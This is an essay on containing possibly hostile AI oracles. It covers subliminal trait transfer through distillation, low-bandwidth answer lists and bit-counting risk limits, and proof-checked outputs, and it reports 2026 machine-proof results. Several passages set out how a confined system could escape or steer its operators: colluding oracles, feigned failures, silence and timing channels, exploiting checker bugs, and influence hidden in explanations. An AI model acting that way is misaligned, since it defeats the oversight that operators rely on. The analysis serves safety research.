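Developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. It can produce a smaller model that does much of what the larger one does. An answer used this way can have an effect even if no person reads it.

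Developers can filter out answers that look harmful before using them, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for instance, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction about cats, on thousands of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the training. In one of Nief and colleagues' own tests, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9 per cent to 50 per cent.

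*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction. That shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. Training the student to pick numbers the same way gives it a similar shift. Because the student is a copy of the same model, the shift makes it talk about cats too. Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased text.

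On this explanation, the effect should depend on whether the teacher and student come from the same base model, since another model would represent cats differently. Cloud and colleagues found that a student with a different base model failed to pick up the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions, mostly in small models that had no chat training, but transfer in its tests was much rarer and weaker without a shared base model. A transfer counted as successful if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. When both models came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of runs succeeded, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When they had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19 per cent succeeded, with a typical gain of less than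 one point.

Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. These probabilities carry much more information than text, and operators can close this channel by releasing only the words.

Reading the numbers one reply at a time may not reveal anything. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that appeared with the same frequencies, and this preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models. In those models the signal was largely in the overall frequencies, so no single reply contained a message that a censor could remove. But the same procedure preserved only 5 to 36 per cent of the effect in a second family of models.

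Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their test with wolves, the figure fell from 50 to 13 per cent when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which uses less computation by training only a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect does not always depend on LoRA.

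It is also unclear how much of a teacher's aims can pass to a student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8 per cent for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic of cats and not the teacher's attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 per cent when the teacher hated it. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a different trait can sometimes transfer more strongly than the one the researchers gave the teacher, so testing a student only for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

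In these experiments, the researchers chose the trait and gave it to the teacher. The experiments did not show any teacher choosing its numbers to influence a later model. To do that, a teacher would need information about how developers would use its output and how that output would affect the student. But subliminal learning can happen without this, so a misaligned system might pass on some of its tendencies by accident.

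Operators can prevent this by keeping a confined system's answers out of training data, or make it less likely by using those answers to train only models with a different base from the confined system's. The number of answers also matters. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 replies, which an oracle giving one short answer a day would take about 27 years to produce.

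## Restricting the output to a few bits

A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick an answer from a short list fixed in advance. The chemist's system becomes one if it can reply only with a number from 1 to 40. A reply then can't contain an argument, a program or thousands of lines of training data. In the most restricted version, the system can only answer yes or no. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists this version among the ways to control an oracle.

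### How many outcomes the system can choose among

If the readers decide in advance how they will respond to each message, a system that sends n bits can choose among at most 2 to the power n courses of action, all of them set by the readers. The chemist's oracle has at most forty options, even if it is a superintelligence. It can get the chemist to make compound 17 or compound 31, but not to send money to a stranger, because none of the forty answers leads her to do that.

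It can choose far better than a die, though, because it may know things about the compounds that she does not. The danger this knowledge can add is limited. If picking an n-bit answer at random would lead to a particular disaster with probability p, a hostile system that knows everything about the world can raise the probability to at most 2 to the power n times p. The disaster can happen only if at least one answer would cause it, and the chance of that is no greater than the sum of the chances for each answer. For a yes-or-no question, a hostile answer can therefore at most double the risk of deciding by coin toss. Ten bits could turn a risk of one in a million into about one in a thousand.

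This depends on the readers keeping to their rule. If the chemist reads "17", becomes curious and starts a conversation with the system, the channel carries more than six bits. The bit count must also include any extra signals, such as silence or a delayed answer.

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, showed that a controller can hold a result steady only with enough different responses to match the disturbances. Suppose eight kinds of weather would each push a ship to a different place unless the helmsman compensates, and the rudder has only two settings. He can at best reduce the eight possible places to four. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby relates this law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

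In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd prove that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system's state lets it reduce uncertainty about that state by at most one bit more than it could without that information. For example, if a switch is equally likely to be on or off, flipping it without seeing it leaves its position just as uncertain, but a controller that knows the position can turn it off every time. So if a reader learns about the world only through an oracle, an n-bit answer lets the reader reduce uncertainty about the world's state by at most n extra bits.

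These are limits on precision, and a system would need to send a great many bits to bring about one exact arrangement of a complicated world. But harm may need very little precision, and neither result accounts for how good or bad a state is. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* gives the examples of a bank password and the combination to a safe. These are short (a six-digit code is just under 20 bits), but knowing one has large effects because people have already arranged the world to respond to it.

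### What a single bit can cost

Suppose a city council has shortlisted two flood-defence policies. One is worth +100 to the city and the other −40, but the council does not know which is which. Choosing by coin toss has an expected value of 30. The council could instead ask an AI system to name one policy and adopt whichever one it names. If the system knows the answer and is honest, the city gets 100, which is 70 more than the expected value of the coin toss. If the system knows the answer but is hostile, the city gets −40, which is 70 less.

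The size of this effect depends on the difference in value between the two policies. If the worse one would cost the city a billion, a hostile adviser could still cause that loss with one bit. But if engineers first examined the policies and replaced the harmful one with another worth +60, the adviser could no longer cause that loss by choosing between them.

| How the council chooses | Policies worth +100 and −40 | Policies worth +100 and +60 |
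|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 30 | 80 |
| Honest adviser | 100 | 100 |
| Hostile adviser | −40 | 60 |

With the original shortlist, following the adviser is better than tossing a coin only if the adviser is more likely to be honest than hostile. With the new one, even a hostile adviser leaves the city better off than if it had adopted neither policy. The channel carries one bit in both cases, so the added safety comes entirely from the engineers' work on the list.

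Nobody can vet the answers to "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" in this way, since an engineer who already knew that restarting was harmless would not need to ask. A rough test of a question is whether the operators would be willing to settle it by flipping a coin. The chemist might choose between two compounds that way, but nobody would use a coin flip to decide whether to restart a reactor. Sometimes the operators can make a question pass the test by changing what they do with the answer. For example, they might respond to "no" with an extra inspection and to "yes" with the inspections they would have carried out anyway. Neither answer is then enough to restart the reactor, but the oracle is less useful because a "yes" no longer saves any work.

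Vetting can also miss the harm of not choosing the best option. One commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, imagines that a hostile AI is about to appear and that one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle might recommend a different action because it expects the new AI to give it the maximum reward. That action could have looked harmless when the operators drew up the list, but choosing it could be disastrous because it would not stop the hostile AI.

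### Longer lists

Each extra bit doubles the number of entries that people must vet, so ten bits mean vetting 1,024. If an expert spends two working days on each entry, a list of 32 takes about three months and a list of 1,024 takes about nine years. A longer list also gives people more chances to miss a disastrous entry. In the next table, the entries' values follow a bell curve with an average of £100,000 and a standard deviation of £30,000, and each entry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous in a way that the vetting missed. These figures are invented too.

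| Bits | Entries to vet | Average value of the best entry | Chance that the list contains a disastrous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | £117,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 32 | £162,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | £197,000 | 10% |

An honest oracle names the best entry, and a hostile one names a disastrous entry if there is one. Increasing the output from one bit to five adds £45,000 to the value of the best entry. Increasing it from five to ten adds another £35,000 but makes the risk about thirty times as large. On these assumptions, a short list provides much of the value with a small fraction of the risk. Longer lists would look better if a few entries were worth far more than the rest, as may be true of drug candidates.

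### Armstrong and O'Rourke's design

Armstrong and O'Rourke analyse the low-bandwidth oracle under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could write would eventually lead to its release. Release gives the oracle the highest possible reward, so it will write such a message if its output is unrestricted. They therefore restrict it to a list L of permitted answers that contains no such message. The oracle would still prefer to escape, but it cannot do so by giving an answer on the list.

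They suggest building L from answers that the operators know or strongly suspect to be safe. If the operators want the oracle to give general answers, they can instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. This method is much weaker, because the estimate may be wrong and nobody examines the individual messages. Even a limit of five letters allows almost 12 million five-letter strings.

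The list defines only part of the question, and the rule for rewarding answers defines the rest. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, L is a list of companies and the implicit question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. Let |L| be the number of companies and r(o) the final rank of the company that the oracle names. The reward is then

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

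With five companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. The operators act on the answer and watch the market for a week, and the episode ends when they give the reward. The oracle must aim only at the reward for its next answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this condition crucial because an oracle with longer-term aims could give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together.

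Some questions have no obvious result to measure. If a funder asks which research project is most likely to succeed and then pays for only that one, it has nothing to compare the project with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The judges' comparison can be entirely subjective, so the funder does not need to define success in advance. But this rewards the oracle for choosing a project the judges will like, which may not be the best one.

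In *Contest*, Armstrong applies the same method to a million projects on AI safety. Identifying one of them takes 20 bits. Vetting each one for ten minutes would take almost a century of working time. The funder could vet only the project that the oracle names, but a hostile oracle could search the million for the bad project most likely to pass the check.

### Answers that make themselves true

The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, so it can increase its reward by changing events instead of predicting them. Suppose the reward is the percentage by which the named company's shares rise. Without an answer from the oracle, company A's shares would rise by 5 per cent, B's by 4 and C's by 1. If investors react to the answer by pushing the named company's shares up another 2 points, the reward is 7 for naming A, 6 for B and 3 for C, so A is still the best answer.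 But if C is a tiny company whose shares would jump by an extra 10 points when named, the reward for naming C is 11. The oracle then names C, whose shares rise the most only because the oracle named it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward *top answer preserving* if the answer that would score highest in a world where the oracle gives a blank reply is also the answer that scores highest when the oracle actually gives it. In symbols, with ∅ for the blank reply and E for the expected value, the condition is

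argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where o′ ranges over every answer on the list, and "argmax" means the answer that makes the expression largest. When the condition holds, the oracle gives the same answer as the paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

In the example with the 2-point boost, the condition holds if the reward is the company's percentage gain but fails if it is the company's rank. Naming B would lift its gain to 6 per cent, ahead of A's 5, so under the rank reward naming either company would earn the top reward. The oracle would have no reason to prefer A, the company that was going to do best anyway.

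A self-fulfilling answer is still one of the listed answers, so the counting argument holds. If all the companies are sound investments, the investor loses little, though the answer is less useful as a forecast.

### Two oracles with five bits each

Operators who trust only very short messages may try to get a longer answer by combining several oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The operators ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has 32 permitted messages, but together they can send 1,024 pairs, which nobody has vetted.

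Suppose one oracle chooses a cleaning product for a hospital's floors and another chooses one for its drains. The hospital has checked all 64 entries on the two lists, and every product is safe when used alone. If one oracle names bleach and the other an ammonia cleaner, the two may mix in a drain and give off poisonous gas, which neither oracle could have caused by itself.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, two oracles have a reason to collude because a dangerous joint message leads to their release, after which both can collect far more reward. The solution is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. Suppose one of 1,024 machines in a factory is leaking gas, and the machines stand in 32 halls of 32. The operators ask the first oracle which hall the leak is in, send someone with a detector to confirm the answer, reward the oracle and shut it down. Then they ask the second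 oracle which machine is leaking. The first oracle gets its reward for naming the right hall, whatever the second one does. This would not work if each oracle gave half of a password, because the halves can only be tested together.

Oracles might also coordinate without communicating. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes one oracle that predicts share prices and another that predicts crop yields. Each predicts what would happen if it were switched off, taking the other's forecasts into account. If the share-price forecasts contained the code of a hostile AI and someone ran it, that AI could control crop production so that the yields contained its code too. A crop forecast containing the code would then be accurate, and the same reasoning applies to the share-price forecasts. The essay's author thinks many low-bandwidth oracles would fail in the same way.

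This thought experiment shows that the harmful forecasts would be consistent with each other, but ordinary forecasts would be too, and it gives no reason to expect the harmful ones. Length is also an obstacle, since a ten-kilobyte program contains 80,000 bits and would take 16,000 five-bit answers to transmit. With two short answers, the more realistic danger is a bad combination like bleach and ammonia.

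### One oracle and many questions

A single yes-or-no oracle can also steer events if people keep asking it questions. Suppose a hospital asks every week which of the same two suppliers, both of them good, should get that week's contract. If the oracle names the same firm 52 times in a row, the other may go out of business and leave the hospital dependent on one company. The chance that 52 coin tosses would all favour that firm is about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion, but an oracle that chose its answers to produce this result could do so every time.

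Yes-or-no answers can also spell out a long message. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano proposed deliberately using such answers to get solutions to hard problems from a hostile system. The operators learn only whether the system has found a valid solution of the kind they asked for. They ask for a solution of a certain length, then for one that begins with 0, and so on until they know every digit. This takes about two questions per bit. Each question goes to a newly created system, which the operators release into a harmless world if it succeeds and destroy if it fails. Christiano hoped that the hostile systems would not influence which valid solution the operators received.

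But a system can pretend to fail. If it hides a solution beginning with 0, the search moves on to solutions beginning with 1. If enough systems do this at the right moments, they could lead the operators to a valid solution that also does harm. Some commenters argued that the systems could coordinate by predicting each other's behaviour, with a few accepting destruction so that another could take control later. Christiano replied that this would not happen if each system cared more about its own fate than about what happened afterwards. He later added a note to the post conceding that the scheme does not work.

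His reply relies on the same idea as Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition about reward. An oracle has no reason to give a worse answer today to gain an opportunity next month unless its aims extend that far. If the hospital's oracle aims only at a high score for this week's delivery, it names the firm that will deliver better this week. It may still name the same firm all year, but only if that firm is better every week.

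This answers the objection for an oracle that has such short-term aims. However, unlike the counting argument, which holds whatever the system's aims are, this reply works only if the operators have succeeded in shaping those aims, and with a misaligned system they have failed. Rewarding each answer separately during training does not guarantee that the system's aims will extend only to the next answer. Wiping its memory between questions may not help much either, because the next question can reveal what it answered before, and a system with long-term aims can predict how it will answer later ones.

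Operators who do not want to rely on the system's aims can limit the total number of bits it sends. If a series of random answers would lead to disaster one time in a billion, ten yes-or-no answers from a hostile oracle can raise the risk to at most about one in a million. Thirty answers could multiply the risk by more than a billion, so a limit that high offers no protection. The operators can also set rules for the whole series. The hospital, for example, could decide that neither supplier may win more than 30 of the 52 contracts.

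### Which tasks fit

A low-bandwidth oracle suits choices among candidates that people have already vetted, especially if the result of each choice is known before the next question is asked. The chemist's forty compounds may qualify. Other examples are choosing which of twenty approved sites to drill first for water, or which of a dozen parts to inspect first when an engine fails. The oracle can be very useful if trying each candidate is slow or expensive. But Armstrong accepts in *Contest* that making the oracle safer this way restricts its users, who can't ask whatever they like or discuss the question at length to clarify its terms. The chemist gets a number without reasons, so she may find a good compound without understanding why it works.

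A design for something new does not fit in a few bits. Suppose the chemist wants the oracle to design a molecule and write it as a line of fifty characters, each from a set of 64. The line carries 300 bits, and the number of possible lines has 91 digits. No one could vet them all, and most would be molecules that nobody had ever considered.

At a laboratory, people or a trusted weaker AI system could propose a few hundred designs, experts could vet them, and the powerful oracle could choose one. This uses the oracle's judgement but not its inventiveness, so the result can be no better than the best design on the list. To get a better design from the oracle, the laboratory would have to let it send a longer message.

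## Outputs that a machine can prove correct

A longer message gives a system more choice only if many different messages could get through. Operators can remove almost all of that choice by fixing a question in advance and accepting an answer only after a program has confirmed it is correct.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky has described a very strict version of this scheme. People choose a theorem and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. The AI writes what it claims is a proof. A proof checker inside the box sends out a 1 if it accepts the proof and a 0 if it rejects it. Thermite then destroys the checker and the proof, so nobody ever reads the proof.

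This bit is safer than the bit the city council received about its flood defences, because the provability oracle can output 1 for an unprovable theorem only if the checker has a fault. It can output 0 for a provable theorem by failing or refusing to write a proof, so a 0 does not mean the theorem is false.

Yudkowsky reaches this design, the provability oracle, at the end of a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions, and adds restrictions as Bob finds weaknesses. She moves it to a sealed chamber on the Moon, adds three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. She wants to ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world safely past advanced AI, but Bob says any answer could steer events towards a hostile AI. When she proposes the provability oracle, he agrees that the complete system might work, but calls it useless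 because finding out whether a famous conjecture is provable would not save the world.

Alice replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that researchers at MIRI hardly ever have to wait for the proof of a theorem that someone can already state, since most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He guesses that the oracle would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own by perhaps a month. Alice then suggests letting the system propose theorems, such as one about the outline of a new AI design. Bob objects that this would again give it a rich output channel and many ways to influence how people build later systems.

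Bob is looking for a pivotal act, so he calls many things useless that other people would pay for. His remark about thinking up theorems matters even to someone with a lower standard, because the oracle can only help with questions that people can state exactly.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

A later proposal tries to get more out of such an oracle, including complete designs. It starts from certificates, which are evidence that makes an answer easy to check. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is right, so that pair is a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether a factory can finish 200 jobs in 30 days is one of these questions, because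 a working timetable proves that it can.

A "no" is harder to certify because the system would have to show that every possible timetable fails, and nobody knows a short certificate that does this in general. The same problem undermined Christiano's plan for questioning hostile systems, because those systems could pretend to fail.

In an interactive proof, the checker tests a claim by asking the system questions that it cannot predict. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right thirty times in a row would be less than one in a billion. If she is right all thirty times, he can be almost certain that the balls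 differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that an ordinary computer, by tossing coins and questioning a powerful but untrustworthy partner, can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that some program could settle with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if that program would run for longer than the age of the universe. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Such problems include working out which player wins many generalised board games with perfect play. The system can prove "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, such as that no timetable works.

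In the proposed oracle, the AI and the checker exchange messages inside the box, and only the verdict comes out. It is unclear whether a real AI could fill this role, because Shamir's theorem puts no useful limit on how long the AI may take, and convincing the checker might require far more computation than finding the answer.

### Extracting a complete design

If a million designs would pass the check and the operators accept any of them, the system's choice carries about 20 bits of information, and it could pick the design that suits its own aims. The operators can prevent this by asking for the shortest valid design, with ties broken alphabetically, so that only one design qualifies.

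The operators can get the design one character at a time. Suppose designs are three digits long and the valid ones are 011, 101 and 110. The operators ask whether any valid design begins with 0, and the system proves that one does. They ask whether any begins with 00, and it proves that none does, so the second digit must be 1. It then proves that 010 is not valid, which leaves 011. The system could not have steered them to 110, because it had to prove every answer. The chemist's 300-bit molecule would take about 300 proved answers, provided she could state in mathematical terms exactly what the molecule must do.

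The first valid design in alphabetical order may still be a bad one, since it has been proved only to meet the specification. But a hostile system did not choose it. If the water company got its pump program this way, the program might contain a fault that emptied a reservoir, but the fault would be accidental. Ordinary testing is more likely to find an accidental fault than one designed to survive the tests.

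### Silence and timing

The system still chooses whether to answer. Operators cannot treat every silence as a refusal, because even an honest system will sometimes fail to find a proof. If they ask 20 questions and the system may stay silent on any of them, it can produce 2^20 (1,048,576) patterns of answers and silences. A hostile system could stay silent about one design so that the operators give up on it and ask about another that serves the system better.

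If the operators stop at the first silence, only 21 patterns remain, because the system can fall silent at any one of the 20 questions or not at all. By the same reasoning as for the low-bandwidth oracle, a hostile system can then make a disaster at most 21 times as likely as it would be if the stopping point were random. The drawback is that the project ends at the first question the system really can't answer. Operators could instead ask the same 20 questions whatever happened, though silences would still affect which designs they ended up with. They could also give the questions to several AI systems and drop any system that failed suspiciously often, but they would need a good idea of how hard each question was.

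The system can also convey information by choosing when to answer. If a verdict can come out in any of 60 minutes, its timing alone can carry almost six bits. Operators can close this channel by releasing every verdict at a fixed time, as in Lampson's masking, provided they also treat a late answer as no answer.

| Rule for 20 questions | Possible patterns | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every question answered, in any of 60 minutes | a 36-digit number | 118 |
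| Fixed release time, silence allowed on any question | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Fixed release time, stop at the first silence | 21 | 4.4 |

### AI proofs in 2026

Machines can now prove research-level theorems, and people keep the proofs instead of destroying them. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language that includes a proof checker. In May 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that five leading journals had accepted papers based on proofs by its system, AxiomProver. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language. It translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Human mathematicians then write the papers. The company says the system has produced complete proofs for some open problems after working alone for about 24 hours.

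In July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one can work back from a formula's outputs to its inputs. The new formula passes the conjecture's test at every point but sends three different inputs to the same output. A counterexample like this is a certificate because anyone can check it by doing the sums. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that Lean had checked the result by the time he woke the next morning.

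OpenAI followed in August with ten results on problems that had been open for a decade or more, and published complete Lean proofs of all ten, according to Quartz. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Its AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed verification.

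On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the results had no formal proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs.

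A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof checker would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

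Outside confirmation has been slow. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and thought seven were relevant, Infobae reported. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean, Infobae reported in late November. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release stressed that its involvement did not validate the results. Many of the manuscripts without Lean proofs still have little more behind them than expert opinion about what checking will find.

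This backlog may shrink quickly. In September the AI developer Anthropic used many agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November it could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

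Alice's prediction about mathematics has held up well, but Bob's complaint that none of it would save the world still stands. One of the October papers gives a method for multiplying whole numbers that breaks a barrier dating from the 1960s. The improvement is too small for any user to notice, because it replaces log n in the running time with log n to the power of about 0.9999999999999.

Bob's other point, that the hard part is thinking up the theorems, may be weakening. In July Buzzard called machines "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions. In October several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the questions it answered, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reported that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model is already doing work that Bob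 thought too dangerous to hand over.

### Reading the proof

Yudkowsky's design destroys the proof because a published proof would carry far more than one bit. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and the system chooses which one people see. Readers then learn the proof's methods, build on them and may train other models on the text.

They may also need help to understand it. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was fairly sure of the proof because it had a Lean certificate, but that humans seemed to understand almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She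 asked GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, to piece together some of its basic claims from passages scattered through the text.

The Lean certificate supports the theorem, but not the surrounding prose or Astra's summary of it. A misaligned system would have much more freedom to influence mathematicians through the explanation than through the theorem. There is no evidence that OpenAI's model did this.

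The release also raises the problem of silence on a large scale, because the model failed to solve thousands of problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them, which would help people judge how capable the model is. But people still couldn't tell whether a given problem was too hard for the model or the model chose not to solve it. Again, nothing suggests that this model held back.

### Errors in the specification and the checker

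A correct proof guarantees only what its formal statement covers. Suppose the water company demands a proof that its new program never lets a reservoir fall below a certain level. A valid proof would rule out the hidden rule that empties a reservoir, but it would not show whether the program wears out the pumps or cuts off the hospital's supply on cold mornings. The company would have to think of those dangers and write them into the specification.

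Mathematicians have the same difficulty, even though their material is much cleaner. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean code and found that they do not match. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but a reader who trusted the paper because the Lean code had been verified would have been relying on a proof of something else.

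Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the question people meant to ask. In late October OpenAI announced progress on another prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. The Lean code runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked that the code corresponded to the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. This division of labour is sensible, but the check took five eminent people about two weeks, even though the problem already had an official statement.

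Letting the AI write the formal statement would be easier, as AxiomProver does when it translates a problem into Lean. An honest system can make mistakes at this step, and a misaligned one could state a slightly different theorem that it preferred to prove. In Yudkowsky's scheme, people write the statement themselves, which is safer but slower.

The checker can also have bugs. If one let a false statement through, a system could use that statement to "prove" anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. A malformed proof might also take control of the computer that runs the checker, as a malicious document can. Both risks are easier to manage than those of an open conversation, because the checker can be small enough for people to examine in detail, and operators can run a second, independently written checker on a separate machine. A capable system might still search for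 a flaw that people had missed, so it is safer to hide the checker's code from it and limit its attempts.

### Proofs about the physical world

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want proofs for what AI systems do as well as for what they tell people. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) they propose that people write down the requirements a system must meet, then build hardware that runs only programs that have a machine-checked proof of meeting them. A powerful AI could write both the program and the proof, and nobody would need to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI, because not even a superintelligence can do what is mathematically impossible.

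*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse wrote with Tegmark, Omohundro and others, divides the task into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

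The water company's world model would contain the equations for flow through its pipes and the expected range of rainfall and demand. The specification might require that the chance of any reservoir running low stay below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to show that the pump program meets this limit for every combination of rain and demand in the range.

The main objection is that the physical world has no exact specification. Axioms supply everything a proof about whole numbers needs, but no list of equations includes every corroded valve or the contractor who drills through a water main. A proof about the model doesn't cover events that the model leaves out. No one can yet define "do not harm people" in terms of pressures and flow rates, either. A powerful AI may make these problems worse if it searches for the cheapest plan that counts as safe under the model. Such a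 search will tend to find the places where the model is wrong, because dangerous plans often look cheap there.

The proponents agree that any guarantee is relative to the world model, but they reply that the model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. If engineers are unsure how much water a river will supply, they can require the proof to hold for the whole range of possibilities. They can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup system when the two diverge. AI systems could help write much better models than people could produce alone. The usual alternative, testing, gives no guarantee for situations that nobody thought to test.

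This reply works well for pumps. Engineers know the relevant physics, the dangerous outcomes are easy to define, and if a program fails the proof, the company loses only some savings. But caution makes the system less useful. Suppose the program cuts the electricity bill by 8 per cent if the proof can assume the river never falls below half its normal flow. If the proof must also cover a dry river, the program has to keep every reservoir nearly full, and the saving might fall to 1 per cent.

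With a new drug or microbe, the ranges are far wider. Nobody can list everything a new molecule might do in one human body, let alone in ten million over thirty years. If a world model allowed for all of those effects, no drug would pass, not even a good one. A narrower model would leave out the side effects people most need to know about. A drug company that still wanted the molecule would have to rely on people to judge it.

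## Outputs that people must judge

Like that molecule, most of what people want from a capable AI system has no complete specification for a proof to cover. A person therefore has to look at the drug, business plan, research paper or large program and decide whether to use it.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a program that calculates each patient's dose of a blood thinner from their weight, age and kidney tests. Too little may lead to a clot, and too much can cause fatal bleeding. The system delivers 4,000 lines of code, and the hospital's pharmacists and programmers must decide whether to let code they did not write set the doses.

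### The dispute over checking

Yudkowsky thinks people cannot make this decision reliably when the output's author is cleverer than they are. He argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that readers could not be sure they had understood all the effects of a plan even if it came from an untrustworthy human of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them. He concludes that no pivotal output is safe to use simply because people have checked it.

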